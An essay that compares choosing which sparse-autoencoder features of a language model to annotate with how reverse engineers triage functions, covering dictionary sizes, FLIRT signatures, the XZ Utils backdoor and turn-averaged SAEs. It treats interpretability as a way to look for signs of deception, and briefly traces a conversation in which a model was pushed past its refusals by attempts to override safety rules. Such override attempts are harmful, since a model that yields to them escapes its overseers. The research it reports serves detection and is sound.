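# Choosing which features of a neural network to annotate when there are millions

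## What there is to annotate, and why most of it will not be studied closely

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that runs on billions of numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, and no engineer knows what each one is for. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes by examining its internal parts. One of its main tools splits a model's internal activity into units called features, many of which match something a person can name, such as a famous bridge or a bug in code. The largest collections run to tens of millions of features. Nobody can study that many, so researchers must choose which ones to examine and describe.

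Reverse engineers face a smaller version of the same choice. They work out what a program does without its source code, often because the program is malicious or its maker keeps the code private. A large program has thousands of parts, and the engineer may have a week. In both settings, an annotation is a name, description or comment recorded for one part. Triage is deciding, before any close study, which parts get attention first and which get none.

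### What an analyst finds in a program

Programmers write source code, which is text with readable names and comments. A compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and engineers call the resulting file a binary. The translation preserves what the program does but loses most of what would explain it. The compiler discards the comments, and developers often strip out the names of internal parts before releasing the file.

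The functions mostly survive. A function is a block of instructions that does one job, such as checking a password or compressing a file, and that other parts of the program can call. To read it, the analyst uses a disassembler, which converts the bytes back into short symbolic instructions, such as a command to add two values or to jump to another address. A decompiler goes further and produces approximate source code. Neither tool can recover the lost names, so the function that checks the password appears under a placeholder like `sub_401A30`.

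Some readable text usually remains in the binary. Imports are functions that the program takes from the operating system or shared libraries, and the binary normally lists them by name so that the system can find them. Strings are runs of text that the program uses, such as error messages, web addresses and file paths. Malware authors often hide both, but in ordinary software they are the best available guide to the code.

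Once the analyst understands a function, they annotate it in the tool's project file by renaming `sub_401A30` to `check_password`, commenting on any odd step and correcting the types of the variables. The tool then shows the new name wherever another function calls this one, so each annotation makes the surrounding code a little easier to read.

### What a researcher finds in a network

A language model comes with no comparable list of parts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. The list is a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

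Neurons are poor units to annotate, though they are the obvious choice. A neuron is a single computing element that outputs one number per token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that most neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. A note on one neuron would be a list of unrelated items, and probably an incomplete one.

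Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from two hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. The second is that models use the fact that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. On this view, the task is to find the directions that correspond to concepts rather than to study individual neurons.

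A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large set, and the whole set is its dictionary. Each feature has a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the reconstruction of an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

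Here $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its strength on this token, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with strengths 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is the offset plus three times direction 12 plus half of direction 907. The strengths come from the encoder, the half of the SAE that reads the activations:

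$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The encoder multiplies the activations by a set of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, adds a constant $c_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero, which is all that ReLU does. A feature with strength zero is inactive and drops out of the sum. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average over a great deal of text:

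$$L(\mathbf{x}) = |\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the true activations and the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on every active feature, proportional to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The penalty includes the length of the direction, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error.

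Newer designs control activity more directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest strengths on each token and set the rest to zero, so they choose the number of active features in advance. The JumpReLU design, which Google uses, learns a threshold for each feature during training and sets any strength below it to zero. Some papers call a unit of the dictionary a "latent" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself represents.

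A label is a short description of a feature, the counterpart of a function's new name. A language model usually writes it from examples of text that activate the feature. Lindsey and colleagues call the labels in their own diagrams "very rough interpretations". A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a given output. Lindsey and colleagues traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". Circuits make the workload much bigger. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections between active features, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

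### How many features there are

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI trained the dictionaries that set the scale of the problem. Templeton and colleagues trained three for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, all on activations from the middle of the network. Gao and colleagues trained one for OpenAI's GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through. Both groups counted a feature as dead if it never activated in ten million tokens of text. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

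| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

A dictionary's nominal size is a poor guide to how many features there are to annotate. Going from the small Claude dictionary to the large one multiplied the features by 32 but the alive features by only roughly 11. OpenAI's dictionary, at half the nominal size of Anthropic's largest, had more alive features. Gao and colleagues credit two changes in training for keeping features alive: they started the encoder as a transposed copy of the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, and they added a second loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, they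 saw up to 90% of features die. Annotators can skip dead features because there is nothing to describe, though a feature for something extremely rare would also look dead on a sample of ten million tokens.

Very few of these features are active on any one token. In each of the three Claude dictionaries, the average was fewer than 300, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features do not capture the remaining variance (up to 35%), so annotating them cannot explain it.

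Since 2024, the number of published dictionaries has grown more than their size. The largest one described in 2025, which Lindsey and colleagues used for the Dallas example, has 30 million features spread over all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation inside the layers instead of reconstructing activations at one point. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of five openly available Google models. Most have 16,000 or 256,000 features, but those at four selected layers of each model go up to a million.

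The 2026 suites are narrower. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for the smallest of its three Qwen models, so the "millions" in the title must be a total over many layers and positions. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a Goodfire company post from February 2026, describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. The SAE was trained on activations from three billion tokens, but the post doesn't give the size of its dictionary.

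Even narrow dictionaries add up to many features across a model's layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used one dictionary of about 16,000 features at each of 26 layers, or 425,984 features for a single small model. The original *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million features, although its developers warn that many of those probably overlap.

### How long it would take to read them

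Suppose a researcher spends five minutes on each alive feature in the large Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, enough to look over some examples of activating text and write a sentence. The dictionary has twelve million alive features, so the job would take a million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. At the same rate, a program with 10,000 functions would take about five months.

The figure of five minutes is only an illustration, and it is too low. Templeton and colleagues wanted evidence of two things before they trusted an interpretation: that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength changes what the model does. Neither check fits into five minutes of reading. Overlap between features would reduce the work, since a researcher could treat near-duplicates as a group. But even if nine features in ten were duplicates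 and took no time, one layer of one model would still require 50 years of work.

Restricting the job to a single input still leaves a lot of reading. At five minutes per feature, reading 300 active features for one token takes 25 hours. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each test example is a pair of inputs, an original and an altered version, and about 10,700 to 31,100 features differed in activation between the two. At the same rate, reading those would take roughly 900 to 2,600 hours per example.

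Language models can write first-pass labels for millions of features more cheaply than people can. Only a small fraction of those features can be studied closely, though, so someone still has to choose which ones.

### Found parts and made parts

The network described so far resembles a very large program, except in where its parts come from. A compiler fixes a program's functions before the analyst sees them. Disassemblers sometimes misjudge where a function begins, and compilers sometimes merge a small function into a larger one, but two analysts who disagree about a boundary can settle it by checking the same bytes.

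Features depend on the dictionary a researcher trains. The researcher chooses the number of features in advance, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this from the number the model really has, which nobody knows. The researcher also sets the dictionary's sparsity, meaning how many features are active at once. McDougall and colleagues offer four sizes at three levels of sparsity for one layer of a Gemma 3 model, which gives twelve different inventories of features for the same activations. Ameisen and colleagues say a researcher can even use raw neurons as the units of a circuit and still learn something useful.

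*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes how smaller dictionaries tend to hold coarse, widely reused features, while larger ones tend to hold more specific features. In the smallest of the Claude dictionaries, for example, one feature responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. In the largest, one feature's strongest activations are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each label is accurate for its own dictionary, but someone looking for "the bridge feature" would find a different feature in each.

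Features are not necessarily arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) presents a theorem for the case where a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of underlying units, called atoms. Under certain conditions on the training text, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still recovers some of them approximately, beginning with the most common, and a larger dictionary recovers more. The theory also predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain both the broad feature and its specific children. A very small dictionary gives cruder features, much as a person allowed only a handful of words might coin "sidewalktree" for two things that usually appear together. It is still an open question whether real models consist of atoms. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be before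 it has a feature for that concept, which fits the theory. Some of He and colleagues' results fit less well. On the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, their dictionary of 65,000 features preserved the model's performance less stably than their dictionary of 16,000. They suspect that the larger dictionary broke stable features into less consistent fragments.

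A note on a feature means little without the name of the feature's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues identify the dictionary by its size at the start of each feature's number, so the bridge feature is 34M/31164353. A reverse engineer's note on `check_password` stays valid until the binary changes, but a note on 34M/31164353 does not automatically carry over to the next dictionary, even if the model has not changed.

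## Setting aside what is already known

Much of a compiled program is code that its author did not write. Programmers use libraries of ready-made functions for routine jobs such as copying memory or converting text to capitals. The build process often copies these functions into the binary, and once the names are removed, they look like the functions the author wrote. An analyst who reads them learns how a standard library works but nothing about this particular program.

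Hex-Rays, which makes the disassembler IDA, writes in its technical description *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* that a mid-sized Windows program in C++ calls 1,000 to 2,500 library functions. At five minutes each, reading them would take 83 to 208 hours, or about two to five working weeks. Hex-Rays also estimates that library functions make up half of an average program. These figures are old (the text describes IDA 3.6, when MS-DOS and OS/2 were still in use), but analysts still encounter programs with thousands of library functions.

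### How IDA recognises a library function

IDA's solution is FLIRT (Fast Library Identification and Recognition Technology). It compares the program with a file of signatures, which are stored patterns that each identify one known library function. A signature starts from the first 32 bytes of the function's machine code.

Some of those bytes differ from program to program. When a function calls another, its machine code has to include the other function's location. The compiler doesn't know that location yet, so it leaves zeros. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, fills in most of the gaps, and the operating system fills in the rest when it loads the program. FLIRT marks these bytes as variant and ignores them when it compares. For a made-up function, the pattern might begin like this:

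`55 8B EC 56 E8 .. .. .. .. 8B F0`

Each pair of characters is one byte. `E8` is the instruction to call another function, and the dots mask the four bytes that specify which one.

Many functions start with the same bytes, such as `55 8B EC`, so FLIRT stores the patterns as a tree. The shared bytes appear once, the tree branches where the functions start to differ, and the functions' names are at the ends of the branches. To check a location in the program, IDA follows only the branches that match the bytes there. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. This matters for large signature files, such as the one for Microsoft's MFC 2.x library, which contains 33,634 names.

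If several functions have the same 32 bytes, FLIRT needs more evidence to separate them:

1. It calculates a checksum, a short number that usually changes if any of the bytes do, from byte 33 up to the next variant byte. For the C function `_chmod`, that covers 20 bytes.
2. If the checksums are equal too, it looks for a later position where all the remaining candidates have different bytes.
3. If there is no such position, it checks which functions the candidates call. `_strupr` and `_strlwr`, which convert text to upper and lower case, differ only in that one calls `_toupper` and the other `_tolower`. IDA must recognise those two first, so it comes back to the undecided cases in a second pass.

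Sometimes a library contains identical code under two names, and none of these tests can separate the copies. Hex-Rays calls this a collision. The person who prepares the signature file chooses which name to keep.

When a function matches, IDA gives it the library name and sometimes a comment, and the analyst can skip it. As with a name entered by hand, the new name also appears wherever the author's code calls the function. IDA identifies the compiler by checking the program's starting point against a separate set of signatures, then loads that compiler's signature file. It also tries to label `main`, where the author's own code usually begins. Some other tools automatically skip recognised library functions before searching a program for suspicious capabilities.

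Hex-Rays designed FLIRT to miss a function rather than give it a wrong name. The analyst has to spend some time reading a missed function, but a wrong name can lead them to skip code that nobody has examined. Signature files therefore leave out functions shorter than four bytes unless they refer to something by name. In a test on a "Hello, world!" program, FLIRT recognised 57 of the 58 library functions and made no false matches. The function it missed was a single instruction long. The test was easy because the tester knew exactly which compiler and library had produced the program.

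### When the bytes change

The same source code can turn into different machine code depending on the compiler, its version and its settings, so a signature made from one build can fail to match the same function in another. The usual remedy is to find out which library version and settings the program's author used, compile the library the same way, and make new signatures from the result.

That remedy failed for Nim, a programming language that some malware authors use. In *Plugin focus*, a guest post on the Hex-Rays website, Unterbrink describes compiling Nim's standard library, making signatures from it, and trying them on a four-line program that prints "Hello World!". IDA recognised far too few functions and missed even the one that prints the text, although the signature file contained an entry for it. The copy in the compiled library was similar to the one in the program, but it set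 up its memory differently and made extra calls, such as one to `EnterCriticalSection`, so the bytes didn't match.

Unterbrink got around this by writing a script that reads the source code of Nim's standard library and generates programs that call its functions. The programs do nothing useful, but compiling them produces the library functions in the same form as in an ordinary Nim program, and he made the signatures from those. Writing the script took more than a week. The signatures are for Nim 1.6.12, though he expects them to work for some other versions. The method can therefore work for new languages, but someone has to make signatures for each one before other analysts can skip its library functions.

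### The XZ Utils backdoor

A correct match shows where a function came from, but the library itself may be malicious. In March 2024, Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that liblzma, a widely used compression library in the XZ Utils package, contained a hidden backdoor. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust, become a maintainer, and put the backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

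The target was OpenSSH, the software that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify it to work with systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. The backdoor replaced two routines in liblzma that run as the login server starts up. It then made the server call the attacker's code instead of a function used in checking login keys. An attacker with the right private key could then run commands on the machine.

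Freund, a software developer who says he is neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, noticed the backdoor through its side effects. Logins were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, was reporting problems. He timed a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. Much of the delay came from the backdoor searching through tables of function names in memory. The attacker had tried to prevent this kind of discovery by making the backdoor stay inactive under some debugging tools and when someone started the server from an ordinary terminal.

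An analyst who trusted library names would have skipped the malicious code, though FLIRT played no part in this case. Signatures made from version 5.6.0 would have labelled the code as ordinary liblzma. Even signatures from a clean version can match an altered function, because FLIRT may check only the opening bytes and miss a later change. Comparing the whole function with an official copy would catch the change, but here the official copy contained the backdoor.

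### What might count as library code in a network

A language model also has features for routine work, such as tracking grammar, spelling and the position of each token. A researcher looking for signs of deception would like to set these features aside, but has no list of them and must decide which kinds are safe to skip.

Dead features are the easiest to set aside, but their number depends on how long one waits for them to activate. The counts for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 used ten million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as dead during training if it has not activated for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 160,000 tokens. The short wait suits the paper's purpose of finding features that need extra training, but an annotator who used it would lose rare features.

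Features for syntax and individual words are a much larger group. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, calls many features "boring" because they deal with parts of the computation that don't matter for safety, "like syntax or the specific tokens used to articulate a decision". The same note adds that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. It doesn't estimate how many features are boring, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

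### Averaging over a whole turn

The note goes on to describe a method that avoids most of the boring features instead of identifying them one by one. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the details. A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the model. An ordinary SAE processes the activations of each token separately, while a turn-averaged SAE processes their average over the turn:

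$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{n}\,(\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{x}_n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the turn and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation vector of token $t$. The average has the same number of dimensions as a single token's vector, so the SAE and its training code need no changes.

Averaging activations over a turn filters out much of the information that changes with every token, such as which word it is and where it falls in the sentence, because those contributions largely cancel out. The topic, the tone, or the fact that the answer is wrong can affect the activations of many tokens, so this information survives. Averaging also shortens the list of features to read. For a conversation with ten turns and 250 tokens in total, and with 128 active features at each of four layers, an ordinary SAE produces 128,000 feature activations and a turn-averaged one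 produces about 5,000.

Der and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, with dictionaries of 32,768 features. In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The most active ordinary features are about digits and arithmetic. One of the turn-averaged features is labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", which is what a person checking the model would want to know.

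They then compared the two kinds of SAE on 2,000 turns held out of training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. To get one list of features per turn from the ordinary SAE, they ranked its features by their highest strength on any token. In the discrimination test, the judge read the labels of the active features and picked which of ten candidate turns they came from. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, whose labels often mention specific words from the text. In the coverage test, the judge saw a summary of the turn and decided which of two lists of labels described it more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time according to Anthropic's June note, and 80% according to the paper.

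The coverage result depends partly on how the researchers prompted the judge. When they supplied the opening words of its answer, a common way to control the format, its preference for turn-averaged features dropped to 51%, which is about chance. Three other combinations of judge and format gave between 68% and 84%. The summaries also favour the new method to some extent. They have 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and their instructions forbid quoting the text, so a label about a particular word has little to match. A measure that compared the labels with the summaries numerically, without a judge, still put turn-averaged features ahead, at 0.66 against 0.62.

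Averaging removes token-level detail, whether or not that detail is boring. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE to reconstruct individual tokens, its error was 1.8, compared with 1 for answering with all zeros. Averaging could also lose a single revealing word in a long message. They also built a nested version, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and the whole set must reconstruct each token. It reconstructed tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but in the coverage test the judge preferred its labels in less than a third of comparisons.

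For questions about a whole response, the loss may be acceptable. Der and colleagues studied a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing requests to producing repetitive nonsense. When they traced the nonsense back through turn-averaged features, they found one for attempts to override safety rules. When they used ordinary features, they found "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which explained nothing. This was one conversation, and the researchers assembled the explanation by hand.

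### Why features have no signatures

FLIRT can recognise `_strupr` in a program that nobody has seen before because two copies from the same build of a library have the same bytes, apart from the masked ones. Features have no such fixed bytes. The nearest equivalent would be to store the direction of a known feature, say one for commas, and look for a similar direction in the next dictionary. The standard measure of similarity between two directions $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

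$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{e}) = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{e}}{|\mathbf{d}|\,|\mathbf{e}|}$$

The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Comparing directions from unrelated models makes no sense, because each model has its own activation space. A fine-tuned model stays close enough to its base model for the base model's features to serve as a known background. For most other purposes, a stored direction could help only with a new dictionary for the same layer of the same model.

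Many features have no match even between two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with only a different random seed, which sets the random values they start from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained such SAEs and paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two dictionaries of 32,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

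Training more dictionaries reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the nearest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed. Matches between those dictionaries may therefore be weaker evidence about the model than they seem.

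Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, a match required only similar directions, and the dictionaries were smaller (Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more). The results also depended on the design of the SAE. In the table, "stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

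| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps the $k$ largest strengths) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design gives the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. Longer training makes the TopK design's features more repeatable only up to a point, and around 8% were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

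Many of the unstable features are boring. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels and 11% of the labels of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32% respectively. A stored list of boring features would therefore have gaps where it would be most useful. It would still have some use, because stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one. If these percentages hold across the whole dictionary, roughly 60% of the "substring" features in the two groups are stable, and a list made from one dictionary would match them in another.

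Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for why the other features fail to reappear when the seed changes. Many different pairs of arrows can be used to describe any position on a flat sheet of paper. Similarly, if the model uses a small region of its activation space for several related things, an SAE can divide that region in many equally good ways, and the seed determines which one it finds. In their data, the unstable features of different dictionaries had different directions but covered much the same region. In an artificial example they built, 80 independent features reappeared almost every time, while 20 that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all of them in real models.

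The shared region allows something a little like a signature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked nearly as well on a new dictionary as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.73. That is good enough for deciding which features to read last, but far from Hex-Rays' standard of almost no false matches. The classifier also cannot name the features it identifies as unstable.

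Leaving unstable features until last seems reasonable on the evidence so far. Removing them from the reconstruction did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. However, the damage was averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that matters a lot on one token in a million would hardly affect the result.

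### Features that are active almost everywhere

Researchers call a feature dense if it is active on a large share of all tokens. Some dense features respond to something specific, even though a feature active on a third of all text seems unlikely to, so density alone may not justify skipping a feature. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several dictionaries for GPT-2. One became more active as the text went on, another became less active, and a third responded to the first token. They also found pairs of dense features with nearly opposite directions, in which the less dense member never seemed to make sense. They suggested that these pairs were a failure of training, with one feature cancelling out the other's mistakes.

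Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the training process or from the model. They took a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, erased the space covered by the dictionary's dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense features. When they instead erased the space covered by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. If the training process produced dense features, they should have appeared in both cases, so the result suggests that the model itself has signals that are active most of the time.

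A feature's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. This is a simpler explanation for the opposite pairs than failed training.

Several of these signals have identifiable functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. In the last layer that Sun and colleagues studied, 21 dense features raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Two other features in that layer affect the model's confidence. When Sun and colleagues removed this pair's direction from the activations, the model's predictions became less spread out over possible next tokens. The effect shrank when they held fixed a later step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that step. The text that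 activates such features reveals little about this role, so a label written from examples would probably miss it.

Another group of features would be difficult to label because what they represent appears to change from one text to the next. In one passage, a pair of opposite features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs by adding a feature's direction while the model was writing, then asked a language model to judge which member of the pair the new text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the judge saw examples from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from elsewhere. The features may work as temporary markers for whatever the text is about at that point, though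 Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

Skipping dense features would save very little time. The 21 letter features make up a fifth of the dense features in their layer, so there are only about 100, and a researcher spending five minutes on each could look through them all in nine hours. Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense features they studied, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. Skipping the whole group would therefore mostly exclude features that nobody understands yet, whereas FLIRT sets a function aside only after matching it to one that somebody has already named.

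## Searching from known clues

After setting library code aside, an analyst may still have thousands of functions unique to the program and must decide which to read first. Most analysts look for something they recognise, such as an error message or a call to the operating system, and read the code around it. Researchers search for features in a similar way, but their clues are pieces of text they give to the model.

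### Where reverse engineers start

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years of experience for *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019). Some analyse malware and others look for vulnerabilities. Each chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the work, nearly always while sharing their screen.

The two groups looked for different things but worked in the same three phases. In the overview, they formed a rough idea of what the program does and picked out the parts that seemed worth reading. In sub-component scanning, they skimmed those parts for familiar patterns. In focused experimentation, they tested a specific guess, usually by running the program under controlled conditions. After each test, they went back to scanning, until they had their answer.

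Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the program's strings and API calls (mostly calls to imported functions) during the overview. Seven already had a particular behaviour in mind and searched for related strings and calls. One ran a program, saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version, and searched the disassembled code for the pop-up's text because he expected the licence check to be near it.

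Participants also used strings and calls when scanning, combining them with other clues. A malware analyst noticed the addresses of well-known websites, calls that open connections, and a check on the result, and concluded that the function tests whether the machine is online. Another participant saw code that counts from 0 to 51 and guessed that it handles a deck of cards. Seven said they search the web for unusual constants, since algorithms such as MD5 start from published numbers.

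When nothing looked familiar, the reverse engineers studied by Votipka and colleagues used cruder rules. One started with the largest functions. Another avoided any function that the program called from a hundred places, because it was probably a routine error check. The researchers did not see any participant read more than 50 lines of code line by line.

Interviews like these show what experienced people do, but not whether another method would work better. The participants had also solved the programs before demonstrating them, so their searches may look more direct than they originally were, although Votipka and colleagues think the effect was small.

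### How much code they skip

To measure how people read code, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded 72 people in *RE-Mind* for a total of 16,325 minutes as they solved two puzzles on a website that resembles a disassembler. Each puzzle was a small program, and participants had to find the input that makes it print "Success!!". The website blurred all the code except the basic block (a run of instructions with no branches into or out of the middle) under the mouse pointer. The two programs had 155 blocks between them, of which 94 mattered for the solution.

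| | Experts (33) | Novices (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never opened (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks opened once, for under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Average number of block visits | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Share of time on irrelevant functions, second program | 8.3% | 8.6% |

Experts skipped more code than novices, but they still looked at most of the code they didn't need. There were 61 irrelevant blocks, so someone who skipped 24 blocks must have opened at least 37 irrelevant ones. The experts stood out by dismissing blocks faster and returning to them less often. Both groups spent about the same share of their time on irrelevant functions, but novices spent nearly four times as many minutes on them.

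Mantovani and colleagues counted everyone who finished within 172 minutes as an expert, because that was the slowest time among people who said they reverse engineer often. Defining experts by speed exaggerates some of these differences and creates part of the gap in total time. The blurring also made glancing at another block slower than in an ordinary disassembler.

The study gives only weak evidence about starting from a clue. Most participants started at `main` and worked forwards, but some started at the code that prints "Success!!" and worked backwards, including six of the 33 experts on the first program and eight on the second. Where they started had no statistically significant effect on solution time, but the programs had only 6 and 14 functions, so a reader would soon reach the important ones from either end. The starting point should matter much more in a program with thousands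 of functions.

### Rules that name a capability

A single call is often too vague to be useful. capa, an open-source tool that the security company FireEye released in 2020, looks for combinations. Analysts write rules that list the calls, constants, strings and other code patterns that typically appear together when a program does a particular thing. Here is a simplified rule:

```
name: create TCP socket
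within one basic block, all of:
    a call to socket
    the number 2   (internet addresses, version 4)
    the number 1   (a continuous stream of data)
    the number 6   (the TCP protocol)
```

The function `socket` prepares a program to communicate, and the numbers passed to it determine how. With 2, 1 and 6, it sets up TCP, which web browsers and many other programs use. With 2, 2 and 17, it sets up UDP, a simpler protocol. From the call alone, the analyst would learn only that the program communicates somehow. The rule requires everything to be in the same basic block because 1, 2 and 6 occur all over any program and are uninformative without the call.

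Other rules allow alternatives, exclude a pattern, or require a minimum number of items from a list. A rule can apply to a single instruction, a whole function or the whole file, and it can build on the results of other rules. After setting aside known library functions, capa reports the capabilities it found and, on request, the location of each match, so the analyst knows where to start reading. It can only identify capabilities that someone has already written a rule for.

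### When the clues are missing

Malware authors know that analysts start from strings and imports, and they can hide these by packing the program. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. The file on disk then shows only the few imports this routine needs, and most of the strings are unreadable. The malware analysts whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed unpack such a program first and then do their usual overview.

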